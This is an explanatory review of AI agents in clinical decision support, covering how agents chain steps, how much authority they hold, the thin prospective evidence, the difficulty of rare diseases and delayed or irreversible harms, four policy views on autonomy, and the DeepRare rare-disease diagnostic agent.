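# Safety of AI agents in clinical decision support: rare conditions, delayed outcomes and irreversible harm

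## What clinical AI agents do and why their errors are hard to see

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or a patient information or recommendations for a decision about care. The oldest systems followed if-then rules, such as showing a warning if a doctor prescribes a drug that clashes with one the patient already takes. Later systems learned from data and produced only a score, such as the probability of a blood infection. Since about 2024, researchers and companies have been building decision support on AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans several steps, uses tools such as record searches or order entry, and adapts to what it finds. Agents' mistakes are hardest to find when the disease is rare or when the effect of a treatment appears only months or years later, and they are most serious when the harm is permanent.

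A clinical AI agent is usually built around a large language model, an AI that produces text in response to text. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) describes how such a model acts. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a request for a patient's latest kidney results. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the request and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then chooses the next step. This loop repeats until the model produces a report, a recommendation or an order. Unlike a chatbot, which answers one turn at a time, an agent works toward the same goal through many turns of the loop. The harness also keeps the logs and sets the permissions, so it matters as much to safety as the model does.

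### One patient, five steps

*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) outlines a case that illustrates the loop. A 72-year-old arrives with chest pain. The blood test shows raised troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases, and the heart tracing is inconclusive. The agent must weigh at least three explanations: a blocked heart artery, a clot in the lung, or a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. Blood thinners are a standard treatment for the first two, but they can kill a patient whose aorta has torn. If this agent has a risk calculator and permission to draft orders, it works in five steps.

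The agent starts by pulling the medication list, past diagnoses, laboratory values and scans from the patient's record. If a cardiologist noted an enlarged aorta four years ago in a letter that the hospital stored as a scanned image, the agent's search may not return it, and nothing on the screen will show that a letter is missing.

The agent then searches the literature using terms from its plan. Because a heart attack is already the leading diagnosis in that plan, the agent retrieves the guideline for heart attacks. The retrieved passage may be out of date, or may not support the sentence that cites it. Ahn describes an oncology agent that Ferber and colleagues tested on 20 fictional patients with gastrointestinal cancers. About three in four of the agent's references (194 of 257) matched what it had written.

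The third step is the risk calculator, a published formula that turns facts such as age and troponin level into a probability. In an experiment by Goodell and colleagues, which Ahn also reports, giving agents task-specific calculators cut wrong answers on clinical calculations from 64% to 4.8% for agents built on GPT models, and from 88% to 16% for agents built on LLaMA models. An agent can still choose the wrong calculator. If the patient has a torn aorta, a formula for heart-attack risk won't detect it, even when the formula is sound and the inputs are correct.

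The agent then proposes a diagnosis. Dinc and Ardic name the main risks at this step: settling on a diagnosis too early, anchoring on the first idea, and failing to recognise a rare but critical condition. A well-designed agent would list the information it lacks and flag its low confidence to a clinician. This one settles on a heart attack and, as its last step, drafts an order for a blood thinner. The order suits the diagnosis, and the diagnosis fits the guideline and the score, so the steps are consistent with each other even though the record they are based on is missing a letter.

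The more steps an agent takes, the more likely it is to make an error. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right in about 77% of cases (0.95⁵). Real errors are not independent. A later step sometimes exposes an earlier mistake, but it can also make the mistake look better supported, as it does for this patient. An error rate per piece of output can also understate the share of patients affected. Ferber's oncology agent gave potentially harmful output in 6 of 245 scored pieces of its answers (2.4%), but those pieces came from only 20 patients, so the six could have involved as many as six of them.

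The chest-pain agent made an error of commission by recommending the blood thinner, which harms this patient, and an error of omission by failing to recommend a scan of the aorta, which the patient needs. The omission is harder to see because a doctor reviewing the draft order can see the blood thinner and question it, but nothing in the order shows that the scan is missing.

### Three degrees of authority

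The harm from a faulty chain of steps depends on what the agent is allowed to do at the end of it. In the most limited arrangement, the agent only advises. For example, it reports a probable heart attack and names the usual treatment, but the doctor must decide what to do and write the order, which gives the doctor a chance to question the advice.

An agent with more authority prepares an order for a clinician to approve. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) presents one such system, Decision2Care. It can choose only from a predefined set of actions, and it records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave to each option. A clinician can consult this record before approving, modifying or rejecting the proposed order. The developers evaluated the system on past cases, so nobody yet knows how clinicians would use the record or whether patients would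 benefit.

The most autonomous agents act alone. In pilots in Utah, for example, AI systems renew or issue certain prescriptions without a doctor's visit. This autonomy changes the risk, according to *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026), because an agent can turn a misheard word into a medication order before any clinician intervenes, whereas the same error in older dictation software produced a flawed note.

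One agent can hold different degrees of authority for different actions. Dinc and Ardic describe a hypothetical agent that monitors a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose needs regular adjustment. It reads each new clotting test and sends alerts on its own, but a human must approve any dose change. Asking whether an agent as a whole is autonomous therefore makes little sense. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, treats human oversight as a safeguard for deployment, not as a capability of the agent. The same software can be limited to giving advice in one hospital and allowed to act in another.

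### Use in 2026

Doctors have taken up AI quickly, though mostly in the advisory role. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. It found that 72% had built at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The survey's headline figure of 81% is a weaker measure of use because it includes another 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered. The most common application was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

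Later figures are higher. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November survey by Doximity, an online network for physicians, in which more than half of respondents said they use AI daily. Members of an online network may be more willing than most to try new software. Usage logs avoid that problem. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes how researchers there and at Brigham and Women's Hospital used logs to study 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and the clinicians in the study submitted 270 million queries over that period. Of these queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, mainly treatment and management,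 and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are least equipped to notice a wrong answer.

These figures do not include agents that draft or place orders, but they show that hundreds of thousands of clinicians already ask an AI system about treatment. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, said that little is known about how this affects patients, and researchers cannot learn this from the logs.

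### How little prospective testing exists

Most of the evidence on clinical agents comes from retrospective studies or simulations. A retrospective study runs the tool on old records whose outcomes are already known, so it cannot show what clinicians would have done with its advice. A prospective study instead follows patients from the moment the tool comes into use.

*Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies of agents, found by searching four databases up to December 2025. Eighteen concerned decision support that combined text, images and other data. Most of the 43 took place in simulations or laboratories, and few measured clinical outcomes or safety. Xu and colleagues graded the evidence for 29 systems, many of them commercial products, on a scale from E0 to E3. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation (E0), and nine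 had only early observation or simulation (E1). None had a prospective study of impact in a working clinic (E2) or a randomized or similar trial showing outcomes relevant to patients (E3). Their search ended in October 2025, so the grades don't reflect later studies.

*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites an earlier review by Gorenshtein and colleagues, which also found no prospective multicentre trials among 20 peer-reviewed studies of agents in clinical medicine. Ordinary AI decision support has been around for longer, but the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* covers 11 studies of systems in actual use and rates all four of the randomized trials among them at high risk of bias.

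Researchers do run trials, though. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, found 73 randomized trials of text- or image-producing AI for medical purposes, published up to April 2026. In 2024, an earlier review had found five trials of language models. The 73 trials cover health information and documentation as well as decision support, and half enrolled 100 people or fewer. Their reporting is also weak where it matters for safety, as only 27 of the 74 published reports gave a full account of the AI's errors.

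Trials of actual agents have begun with low-risk work. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an agent that helps patients prepare for an appointment with a chatbot given minimal instructions. Testing of an agent that takes histories and suggests diagnoses has reached the feasibility stage. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 adults typed their histories to AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while human supervisors watched every conversation live. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. This is encouraging, but zero events in 100 patients is still compatible with a true rate of about 3% (as a rule of thumb, the upper 95% limit is 3 divided by the number of patients). The study also had no comparison group.

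*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* acknowledges that its simulated tests do not follow a disease over time and may overestimate how reliable agents are in atypical clinical settings.

### Rare, late and permanent

A rare disease affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000, and an ultra-rare disease fewer than 1 in 50,000. One example is acute intermittent porphyria, an inherited fault in how the body makes part of its haemoglobin, which causes severe abdominal pain that can be mistaken for a surgical emergency. Some agents specialise in diagnosing such diseases, but a general trial will seldom test an agent on any particular one. In a random sample of 100 people from the general population, the chance that at least one has a given disease that affects 1 person in 2,000 is about 5%.

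An outcome is delayed when the result that matters arrives long after the decision. A doctor who decides against investigating a patient's bowel symptoms may learn only years later that a growth has become cancer. Until then, the decision and any software that recommended it appear sound.

Confounding is a distortion that arises when a third factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. In medicine that factor is often the patient's condition, and the distortion is then called confounding by indication. For example, doctors reserve certain powerful antibiotics for the sickest patients, who die more often than patients given ordinary antibiotics. Someone who looked only at the death rates might conclude that the powerful drugs caused the extra deaths.

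Irreversible harm is injury that no later treatment can undo. It can come from acting or from failing to act in time. For example, giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head, can cause permanent blindness if steroid treatment starts too late.

Doctors have ways of coping with rare conditions, delayed outcomes and irreversible harm, but these problems are much worse in combination. Valproate, a widely used epilepsy drug, is an example. People with certain mutations in a gene called POLG run a high risk of fatal liver failure if they take it. The mutations are rare, and a child who carries them may at first look like any other child with seizures. The liver tends to fail weeks or months after the first dose. The inherited disease can also destroy the liver without any drug, so a single death does not show whether valproate was responsible. Drug labels now carry a warning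 that an agent can look up, but physicians could write it only after patients' livers had failed.

Suppose a hypothetical hospital network sees 200,000 patients a year, and 1 in 100,000 has a disease in which an agent's usual recommendation is harmful. Of the two such patients each year, the treatment injures one, and the injury shows after two years. Suppose three injuries are enough for somebody to suspect a pattern. The third injured patient is treated in year three and the injury shows in year five, by which time two more patients have received a treatment that will injure them. If the harm were immediate and reversible, the network would find the problem two years sooner and the three patients would recover. If the disease sometimes caused the same injury by itself, three cases would not be enough and detection would take longer.

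Pooling records only partly solves this problem. If fifty such networks used the same agent and shared their data, the pooled records would include three of these patients, treated and injured, within about three weeks. But the injuries would still take two years to show, and in that time about a hundred more patients would receive a treatment that injures them.

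## Four views on when an agent may advise or act

People who work on clinical AI disagree about how much evidence an agent needs before routine use, and about who should make the decisions after that. Under *outcome trials first*, developers would have to show in trials that an agent improves patients' outcomes before hospitals adopt it. Under *monitored release*, hospitals would adopt useful agents early and watch them closely, because withholding them also harms patients. Under *clinician decides*, an agent may advise, but a qualified human must make every decision. Under *limited autonomy*, an agent may act alone within a narrow list of tasks, with less review as its record grows.

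"Outcome trials first" and "monitored release" are competing views on when to adopt an agent, while "clinician decides" and "limited autonomy" are competing views on how much authority to give it. A hospital could therefore adopt an agent early and still require a doctor to sign every order. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification.

### Outcome trials first

One view is that routine use of an agent should wait for trials that measure outcomes in the patients most at risk. Its supporters argue that only patients' outcomes show whether an agent helps, and that existing studies have rarely measured outcomes in these patients. If both claims are true, nobody knows whether an agent is safe for them.

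Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician, defends the premise about outcomes in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, written in August 2026. Hospitals have measured the quality of care for decades, and they distinguish processes, such as following a guideline, from outcomes, meaning what happens to the patient. Ranji concludes from this history that better processes do not necessarily bring better outcomes. Many of the studies in which AI outperforms doctors measure processes such as gathering information, choosing tests and naming a diagnosis. In a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, a decision-support system built on a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but it had no effect on treatment failure, the trial's main outcome.

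Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, add that researchers have tested these systems on the wrong patients. They focus on autonomous triage, in which an AI decides how urgently a patient needs care with little or no help from a clinician. The patients who matter most in triage have a dangerous disease that does not look dangerous. In one illustrative case, a 41-year-old woman reports a headache that began the day before. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, and the AI does not ask. It suggests a tension headache or migraine and assigns her to routine follow-up.

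Researchers exclude patients like her in several ways, mostly for good reasons. AMIE, the Google system that takes histories, became known for its consultations with actors who played patients. Actors follow a script, so they don't leave out a symptom because it seems trivial, as a real patient might. When researchers tested AMIE in a real clinic, triage staff had already decided that none of the 100 participants needed emergency care. Each participant also had to have a single main complaint, speak English and use a computer instead of a phone.

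Other studies narrow the group of patients further. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an agent that outperformed physicians on some of more than 500 emergency department cases. The agent got each patient's history from a discharge summary that clinicians had already written, and the researchers excluded cases with incomplete records. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* reports that a study of K Health, an AI tool that questions patients before a virtual urgent care visit, kept 733 of 1,023 visits, all for common complaints such as respiratory or urinary symptoms.

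The clearest figures come from a study of an autonomous primary care system, which Sivanathan and colleagues also discuss. Across 1,094 encounters, the AI's first-choice diagnosis agreed with the clinician's 96.3% of the time, but that figure covers only cases in which the system's confidence passed a preset threshold. In cases below the threshold, they agreed 87.0% of the time, so disagreement was about three and a half times as common (13.0% against 3.7%). The study also included only visits about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis.

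A study's entry rules can exclude many of the patients whose disease an agent would miss. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people who seek care have a dangerous disease with misleading symptoms, and that an agent misses it in half of them. In ordinary use, the agent would miss 10 cases. If the entry rules exclude 18 of the 20 patients, the researchers should expect to see one miss, and there is a one-in-four chance that they will see none.

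The criticism is weaker against the confidence threshold than against the other restrictions, because an agent that defers its doubtful cases in a study can also defer them in a clinic. The 96.3% figure then fairly describes the cases it answers, provided that somebody looks after the rest. But a clinic can't limit the agent to patients with a single, clear-cut problem, because nobody knows at the start of a visit which patients those are.

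Diagnosing the same disease is easier with complete, well-organized information. In a randomized study of 1,298 members of the public, three language models from 2024 identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers supplied the details. When people described the problem in conversation, the figure fell below 34.5%, and they did no better than a control group without AI. Developers can narrow this gap by having agents interview people systematically about their symptoms. In a later randomized study of 13,917 people, agents that did this produced more accurate lists of possible diagnoses than clinicians who worked from the same conversations. Sivanathan and colleagues reply that accuracy on everyday illness does not establish safety in rare, catastrophic cases.

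They ask for stress tests before anyone trusts an AI with unsupervised triage. Evaluators would create simulated patients who withhold known pieces of their history, varying how much is missing. They would penalise a missed emergency more than an unnecessary scan, but would also penalise an AI that sends everyone to hospital. They would also have to validate the simulation. Clinicians should be unable to tell its transcripts from real ones, dangerous diseases should appear as often as they do in life, and scores should predict how real patients fare. Nobody can meet that last requirement without measuring real outcomes, which leads back to Ranji's position.

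Goodman and Morgan (2026) published *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more than ever* days after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its requirements for some clinical AI. With older tools, a human at least in theory checked each output before acting. Agents are often meant to work independently while humans monitor them and take over the difficult cases, which works only if the AI recognises which cases are difficult. Goodman and Morgan compare the human monitor to a school principal who learns of a problem when a student turns up at the office.

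Handing a case from the agent to a doctor carries its own risk. A summary that is too short may omit what the doctor needs, and one that is too long may obscure the important detail or prompt needless tests. Goodman and Morgan want small controlled studies of how best to hand over cases, and larger pragmatic trials, which test a tool under everyday conditions, to track doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes. They also expect research to continue as products spread, so they do not demand a trial before every release.

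The argument for trials also assumes that a feasible trial would include the patients whom earlier studies left out. This unstated premise is the one most open to doubt. Even a trial that enrolled 10,000 people from the general population would have only about a 10% chance of including anyone with a disease that affects 1 person in 100,000. The trial would also have to run for as long as the harm takes to appear, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. A trial can show whether an agent helps people with common diseases and whether it misses common emergencies, but waiting for one may not reveal how the agent performs on the rarest diseases.

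### Monitored release

While a trial runs, most patients continue to receive existing care, which for some means seeing no specialist. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a safety test from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Doing nothing carried more potential for severe harm than any model they tested. They argue that a doctor who promises to do no harm must also count the harm of leaving things as they are.

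The argument for monitored release depends on three premises: some patients now get expert advice too late or never, an agent would give them better care than they currently receive, and close monitoring would expose any serious harm soon enough to limit it. If all three hold, more patients will be harmed if a hospital waits for a trial than if it starts using the agent now.

However, comparing the AI with doing nothing makes it look better than it should. A patient waiting for a specialist usually still has a primary care doctor, who can order tests, start treatment or send the patient to an emergency department. The right comparison is with what that doctor would do without the AI.

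Wu and colleagues give reasons for early release but stop short of calling for it. They want explicit safety testing and continuous surveillance of AI systems in use. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, went further in support of early release in January 2026. Goodman and Morgan report that he said the agency was there to promote AI and to "get out of the way", a statement that does not address monitoring.

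A simple inequality shows when early release is the better bet. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is better than present care, and *T* the number of years a trial would take. If the agent is better, it prevents *b* injuries a year. If it is worse, it causes *c* extra injuries a year until monitoring exposes the problem after *D* years. Early release prevents more injuries than it causes, on average, when

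*p* × *T* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *D* × *c*

Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of being better, the trial would take three years, a good agent would prevent 100 injuries a year and a bad one would cause 200. The left side is then 240 and the right side is 40 × *D*. If monitoring finds the harm within a year, early release is much better. The two options break even if finding the harm takes six years, and waiting is better if it takes longer.

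The calculation assumes that the trial would have detected the harm. A trial can easily miss harm when the disease is very rare, and in that case waiting only postpones the injuries. The calculation also counts all injuries equally, although permanent blindness is far worse than a temporary rash.

The most doubtful premise is that monitoring works quickly. In the hypothetical hospital network described earlier, a pattern emerged only in the fifth year, and real monitoring may be slower. Goodman and Morgan point out that much of the data on new AI products will sit outside ordinary clinical settings, so independent researchers will see it only if companies choose to share it. Without that access, an early release would lack the safeguard that justifies it.

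### Clinician decides

Medical associations want AI in use, but with a doctor in charge. At their annual meeting in June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association, or AMA, adopted policies under which AI should serve as an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker". The American College of Physicians similarly holds that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". The AMA has also ruled out licensing AI as a physician, as it explains in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

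The associations base this view on what a medical decision involves. In its framework for the physician's role, the AMA assigns doctors the work of weighing competing risks, coping with uncertainty and fitting the choice to a patient's circumstances and goals. AI can supply information for that work, but the doctor is accountable for the result. The argument is that a good decision requires both judgment about a particular person and someone to answer for it, and only a qualified human can provide both. A human who reviews an agent's advice will also, on this view, catch enough of its mistakes, so the human should make every decision.

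In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. The case of the patient with the torn aorta illustrates his concern. The agent drafted the order for a blood thinner using only the record. A doctor at the bedside could compare the pulse in both arms, and a clear difference would suggest a tear. On this view, a clinician adds new information as well as a second opinion on what is already in the record.

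What counts as a "decision" is less clear for an agent than for a risk score. An agent chooses which records to fetch and which guideline to search for, and those choices shape its advice before anyone reviews it. Dinc and Ardic allow agents to gather information and prepare material on their own, but require a clinician to explicitly approve high-impact actions. That rule is workable for a drug order, but it helps less when a search fails to return a cardiologist's letter, because the agent never presents that failure for approval.

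The AMA itself has begun to plan for agents that do more than advise. In October 2026 it released a framework for agents that take on clinical functions (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). Its underlying principle is that such agents must be supported by evidence and keep performing well. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. The AMA therefore seems to leave room for agents to act alone in some cases.

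The premise that reviewers will catch enough mistakes has the least support. Wu and colleagues argue that time pressure and mental overload weaken human review, and that review gets harder as AI improves because doctors learn to trust a system that is usually right. In a study of decision support in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, cited by Sivanathan and colleagues, harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters even though 99% of the advice fitted local guidelines. Clinicians followed the harmful advice fully or partly in 59% of those cases, or roughly 46 of every 1,000 encounters. Although review often failed, follow-up found that no patient had been injured as a result, so these figures don't measure how much harm such failures cause.

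### Limited autonomy

If human reviewers miss many errors, a hospital can try to improve the review or remove it where it does little good. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal JAMA for removing it. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, opposes both the associations and the physician Robert Wachter, who expects doctors with AI to provide the best care and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class".

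Emanuel and colleagues argue that AI alone already rivals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks: eliciting information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They add that once AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, a human who checks its work makes the results worse. They conclude that AI should perform these tasks without human review, because patients should get the best care available. They expect it to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

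Wu and colleagues give a different reason, which holds even if AI is no better than doctors. AI systems produce too many recommendations for people to keep reviewing each one, and health systems are already moving towards auditing the system as a whole. A hospital that accepts this has a reason to reserve its doctors' attention for the cases where they add the most.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) sets out the evidence for the JAMA essay. A 2024 meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, that compared humans, AI and the two together. When humans did better than AI, pairing the two improved results. When AI did better, the pair did worse than AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues suggest two causes.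 People, especially experts, tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose skill, as researchers have observed in endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

Some arithmetic shows how a competent reviewer can make things worse. Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *k* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review raises accuracy only when

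*e* × *k* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer makes fewer than about 2.6% of the correct answers wrong. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, that limit drops to about 0.5%, because the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to get wrong.

Accuracy counts every error equally, though, and some errors harm patients far more than others. If correcting the AI's mistake saves a life and a wrong override leads to an unnecessary scan, review can lower accuracy and still prevent harm. The experiments in the meta-analysis therefore do not show whether a hospital should drop review when one kind of error is far worse than the other.

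For patients with unusual problems, at least, the most doubtful premise is that AI alone is better. In one study that the essay's supporters rely on, physicians preferred AMIE to other physicians in 159 simulated examinations, the kind of test that Sivanathan and colleagues criticise. In another, OpenAI's o3 model listed the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In a third, a Microsoft system made the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

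Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that in a few recent studies physicians alone matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features. The meta-analysis found that pairing a human with AI helps when the human is better, which suggests that pairing would help these patients. A hospital would need to identify them before deciding whose cases to review.

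The best example for limited autonomy is a much narrower task, adjusting insulin doses. In a 2023 randomized trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care from physicians. Blood sugar readings show within days whether a dose is too high or too low, so the next dose can correct it. Ranji's objection still applies, because reaching the right dose sooner is a step towards better health but doesn't prove that patients will have fewer complications.

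The essay makes a stronger claim than the view it supports. Utah's prescribing pilots use a fixed list of tasks and loosen review in stages, which the essay does not propose. epocrates, a publisher of clinical reference tools, drew from the essay the more modest conclusion that the near-term question is which mental tasks to separate from the rest and who is responsible for them.

Two of the four authors have a financial stake in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The essay angered many doctors, but Vinay Prasad, also a physician, thought its central claim was entirely possible and was surprised that anyone would disagree.

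### Where the views overlap

Ranji, who asks for evidence on outcomes, is also an author of the NOHARM study, whose discussion contains the best argument for early release. The two positions are compatible because a person can believe that delay harms patients and still deny that a high test score proves a benefit.

Other critics make similar concessions. Goodman and Morgan call access to care in the United States "abysmal" and say they are cautiously enthusiastic about what AI could do for it. A 2026 resolution submitted to the AMA opposes letting AI prescribe in a physician's place but acknowledges that AI can help rural doctors provide care similar to that in cities.

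There is also broad support for setting an agent's authority task by task. Sivanathan and colleagues criticize unsupervised triage, not tools that advise clinicians. Under the AMA's framework, what an agent may do depends on the situation. Emanuel and colleagues leave surgery and childbirth to humans because current robots cannot manage them alone.

Nearly everyone wants monitoring after release. Goodman and Morgan want evaluations in real use so that researchers catch problems quickly, and Wu and colleagues want continuous surveillance. Another resolution before the AMA (2026) would establish regular meetings, as often as weekly, to review the outcomes of every patient whose care involved an AI recommendation, including delayed consequences of earlier care. A hospital that held these meetings would do much of what monitored release requires, while a doctor still made each decision.

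The remaining disagreement is largely about what to do while evidence is missing, and how long it will stay missing.

### The questions of fact that divide them

Much of the dispute would shrink if researchers could answer seven questions.

- How well do agents diagnose diseases with few recorded cases? If they miss more of them than doctors do, a good average record is a poor reason to let them act alone. If doctors miss even more, the case for early release becomes stronger.
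- Can an agent tell when to defer? Limited autonomy depends on this, because no human sees a case before the agent acts on it unless the agent passes it on.
- Can researchers learn which treatments work from old records, given that sicker patients receive more treatment? If they can, hospitals will need fewer new trials. If they can't, an agent trained on those records may recommend the wrong treatment with confidence.
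- How soon can a hospital detect harm that appears months or years later? In the example above, early release was the better choice if detection took less than six years and the worse choice if it took longer.
- How many of an agent's errors do clinicians catch, and how many of its correct answers do they override? The case for *clinician decides* needs the first number to be high, while Emanuel and colleagues expect the second to cancel the benefit.
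- Can hospitals identify the steps that no one can undo, and stop an agent before it takes them? If so, they could let it act alone on the rest with less risk. This won't help when the irreversible harm comes from a test that the agent never suggested.
- Who pays, both for the care and for the injuries? Insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, as epocrates notes, and the rules on liability assume that a human is supervising. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that resistance to AI's growing role is delaying the discussion of how to pay for it. Goodman and Morgan worry that companies have too little incentive to build cautious agents, and a company that had to compensate injured patients would have more.

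## How well agents diagnose diseases with few recorded cases

Most medical AI learns from examples. In supervised training, developers give a model the records of many patients whose diagnoses they already know, and adjust it until its answers match those diagnoses. This works for pneumonia, which every large hospital treats daily, but fails for a disease with three recorded patients.

Suppose the records of three patients with the same rare disease show which of 1,000 possible findings each patient had, and that any finding unrelated to the disease occurs in one patient in ten. The chance that all three share a particular unrelated finding is 1 in 1,000, so on average about one will appear in all three records by coincidence. A model can't distinguish it from a real sign of the disease using these records alone. The usual training goal adds to the problem, because a model that never diagnoses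 a disease affecting 1 patient in 100,000 is right 99.999% of the time. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Rare Diseases*, add that the same rare disease can present quite differently in different patients and may take years to unfold.

A geneticist who has never seen a patient with a particular rare disease can recognise it after reading a paper about two affected families. Agents for rare diseases similarly look up information they were not trained on.

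### Four things to look up

The first resource is the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a dictionary of symptoms that gives a code to each of more than 18,000 abnormalities, so that "fits" and "convulsions" in two doctors' notes both become the code for seizures. Reference databases such as Orphanet and OMIM list the abnormalities that go with each disease, and a program can compare a patient's codes with those lists. Rare findings count for more in the comparison, and a common measure of a finding's weight is its information content, −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the share of diseases for which the finding is listed. A finding listed for one disease in four has a weight of 2 bits, and one listed for one disease in 1,024 has a weight of 10 bits.

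About 80% of rare diseases are genetic, so an agent may also receive a table of the patient's gene variants. Alan Beggs, who directs a rare disease research center at Boston Children's Hospital, says in OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026) that one patient's table has perhaps 500,000 rows, each a difference in the DNA. Removing the differences that are common in the population still leaves up to 10,000, spread over 500 to 1,000 genes.

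The agent can search case databases for earlier patients with similar codes. It can also search the literature for findings published after its model was trained, which matters because researchers describe some 260 to 280 new rare genetic diseases a year.

### DeepRare, step by step

DeepRare, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University with partner hospitals, uses all four. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a host model that directs the work and "agent servers" that each do one job. The host stores the servers' findings in a shared memory. The default host is DeepSeek-V3, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

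The doctor can start a case with a written description, HPO codes, a gene file or a mixture of these. If there is text, one server uses a language model to pick out the abnormalities and matches each phrase to the nearest HPO term. It discards any phrase that scores below 0.8 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

The agent then gathers evidence. A search server queries the web, medical journals and rare disease databases. A case server searches a bank of 67,795 earlier patients, picks the 50 with codes most similar to the current patient's, and reorders them with a second model trained on medical searches. Two older diagnostic programs also suggest diagnoses. If there is a gene file, the widely used program Exomiser ranks the variants by how damaging they look and how well the associated diseases fit the patient.

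The host drafts a list of diseases from this material. It then searches for each disease by name and judges whether the new evidence fits the patient. If it rejects every candidate, it starts again with a deeper search, and repeats this until it accepts at least one disease. The doctor receives a ranked list with an explanation and links for each entry. The loop cannot end without a candidate, even if the patient's disease is in none of the sources.

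About half of DeepRare's accuracy comes from looking things up. On five public collections of cases, GPT-4o ranked the correct disease first 26% of the time on average when working alone, and 55% of the time as DeepRare's host model. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 27% to 57%. The choice of host model made little difference.

### What DeepRare's scores measure

The version that *Nature* published in February 2026 covers 2,919 diseases. The system it describes ranked the correct disease first in an average of 57.18% of cases (Recall@1), compared with 33.39% for the next best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode.

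DeepRare's scores on individual datasets varied widely around its average. It scored 78% on 40 cases taken from research papers, which tend to describe typical patients clearly. It scored 29% on 1,875 hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patients at a Boston hospital, even though its case bank included earlier patients from the same hospital. It scored 58% at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, where the bank held 4,845 of the hospital's own earlier cases. DeepRare might not do as well at a hospital without such a bank.

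Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five physicians who each had at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 64.4% of 163 Xinhua cases, compared with an average of 54.6% for the physicians. The researchers had excluded 37 of the original 200 cases because physicians judged that the outpatient notes had too little information. If DeepRare and the physicians had all failed on those 37, their scores would have been about 52% and 45%. The exclusions therefore raised both scores but don't explain DeepRare's lead.

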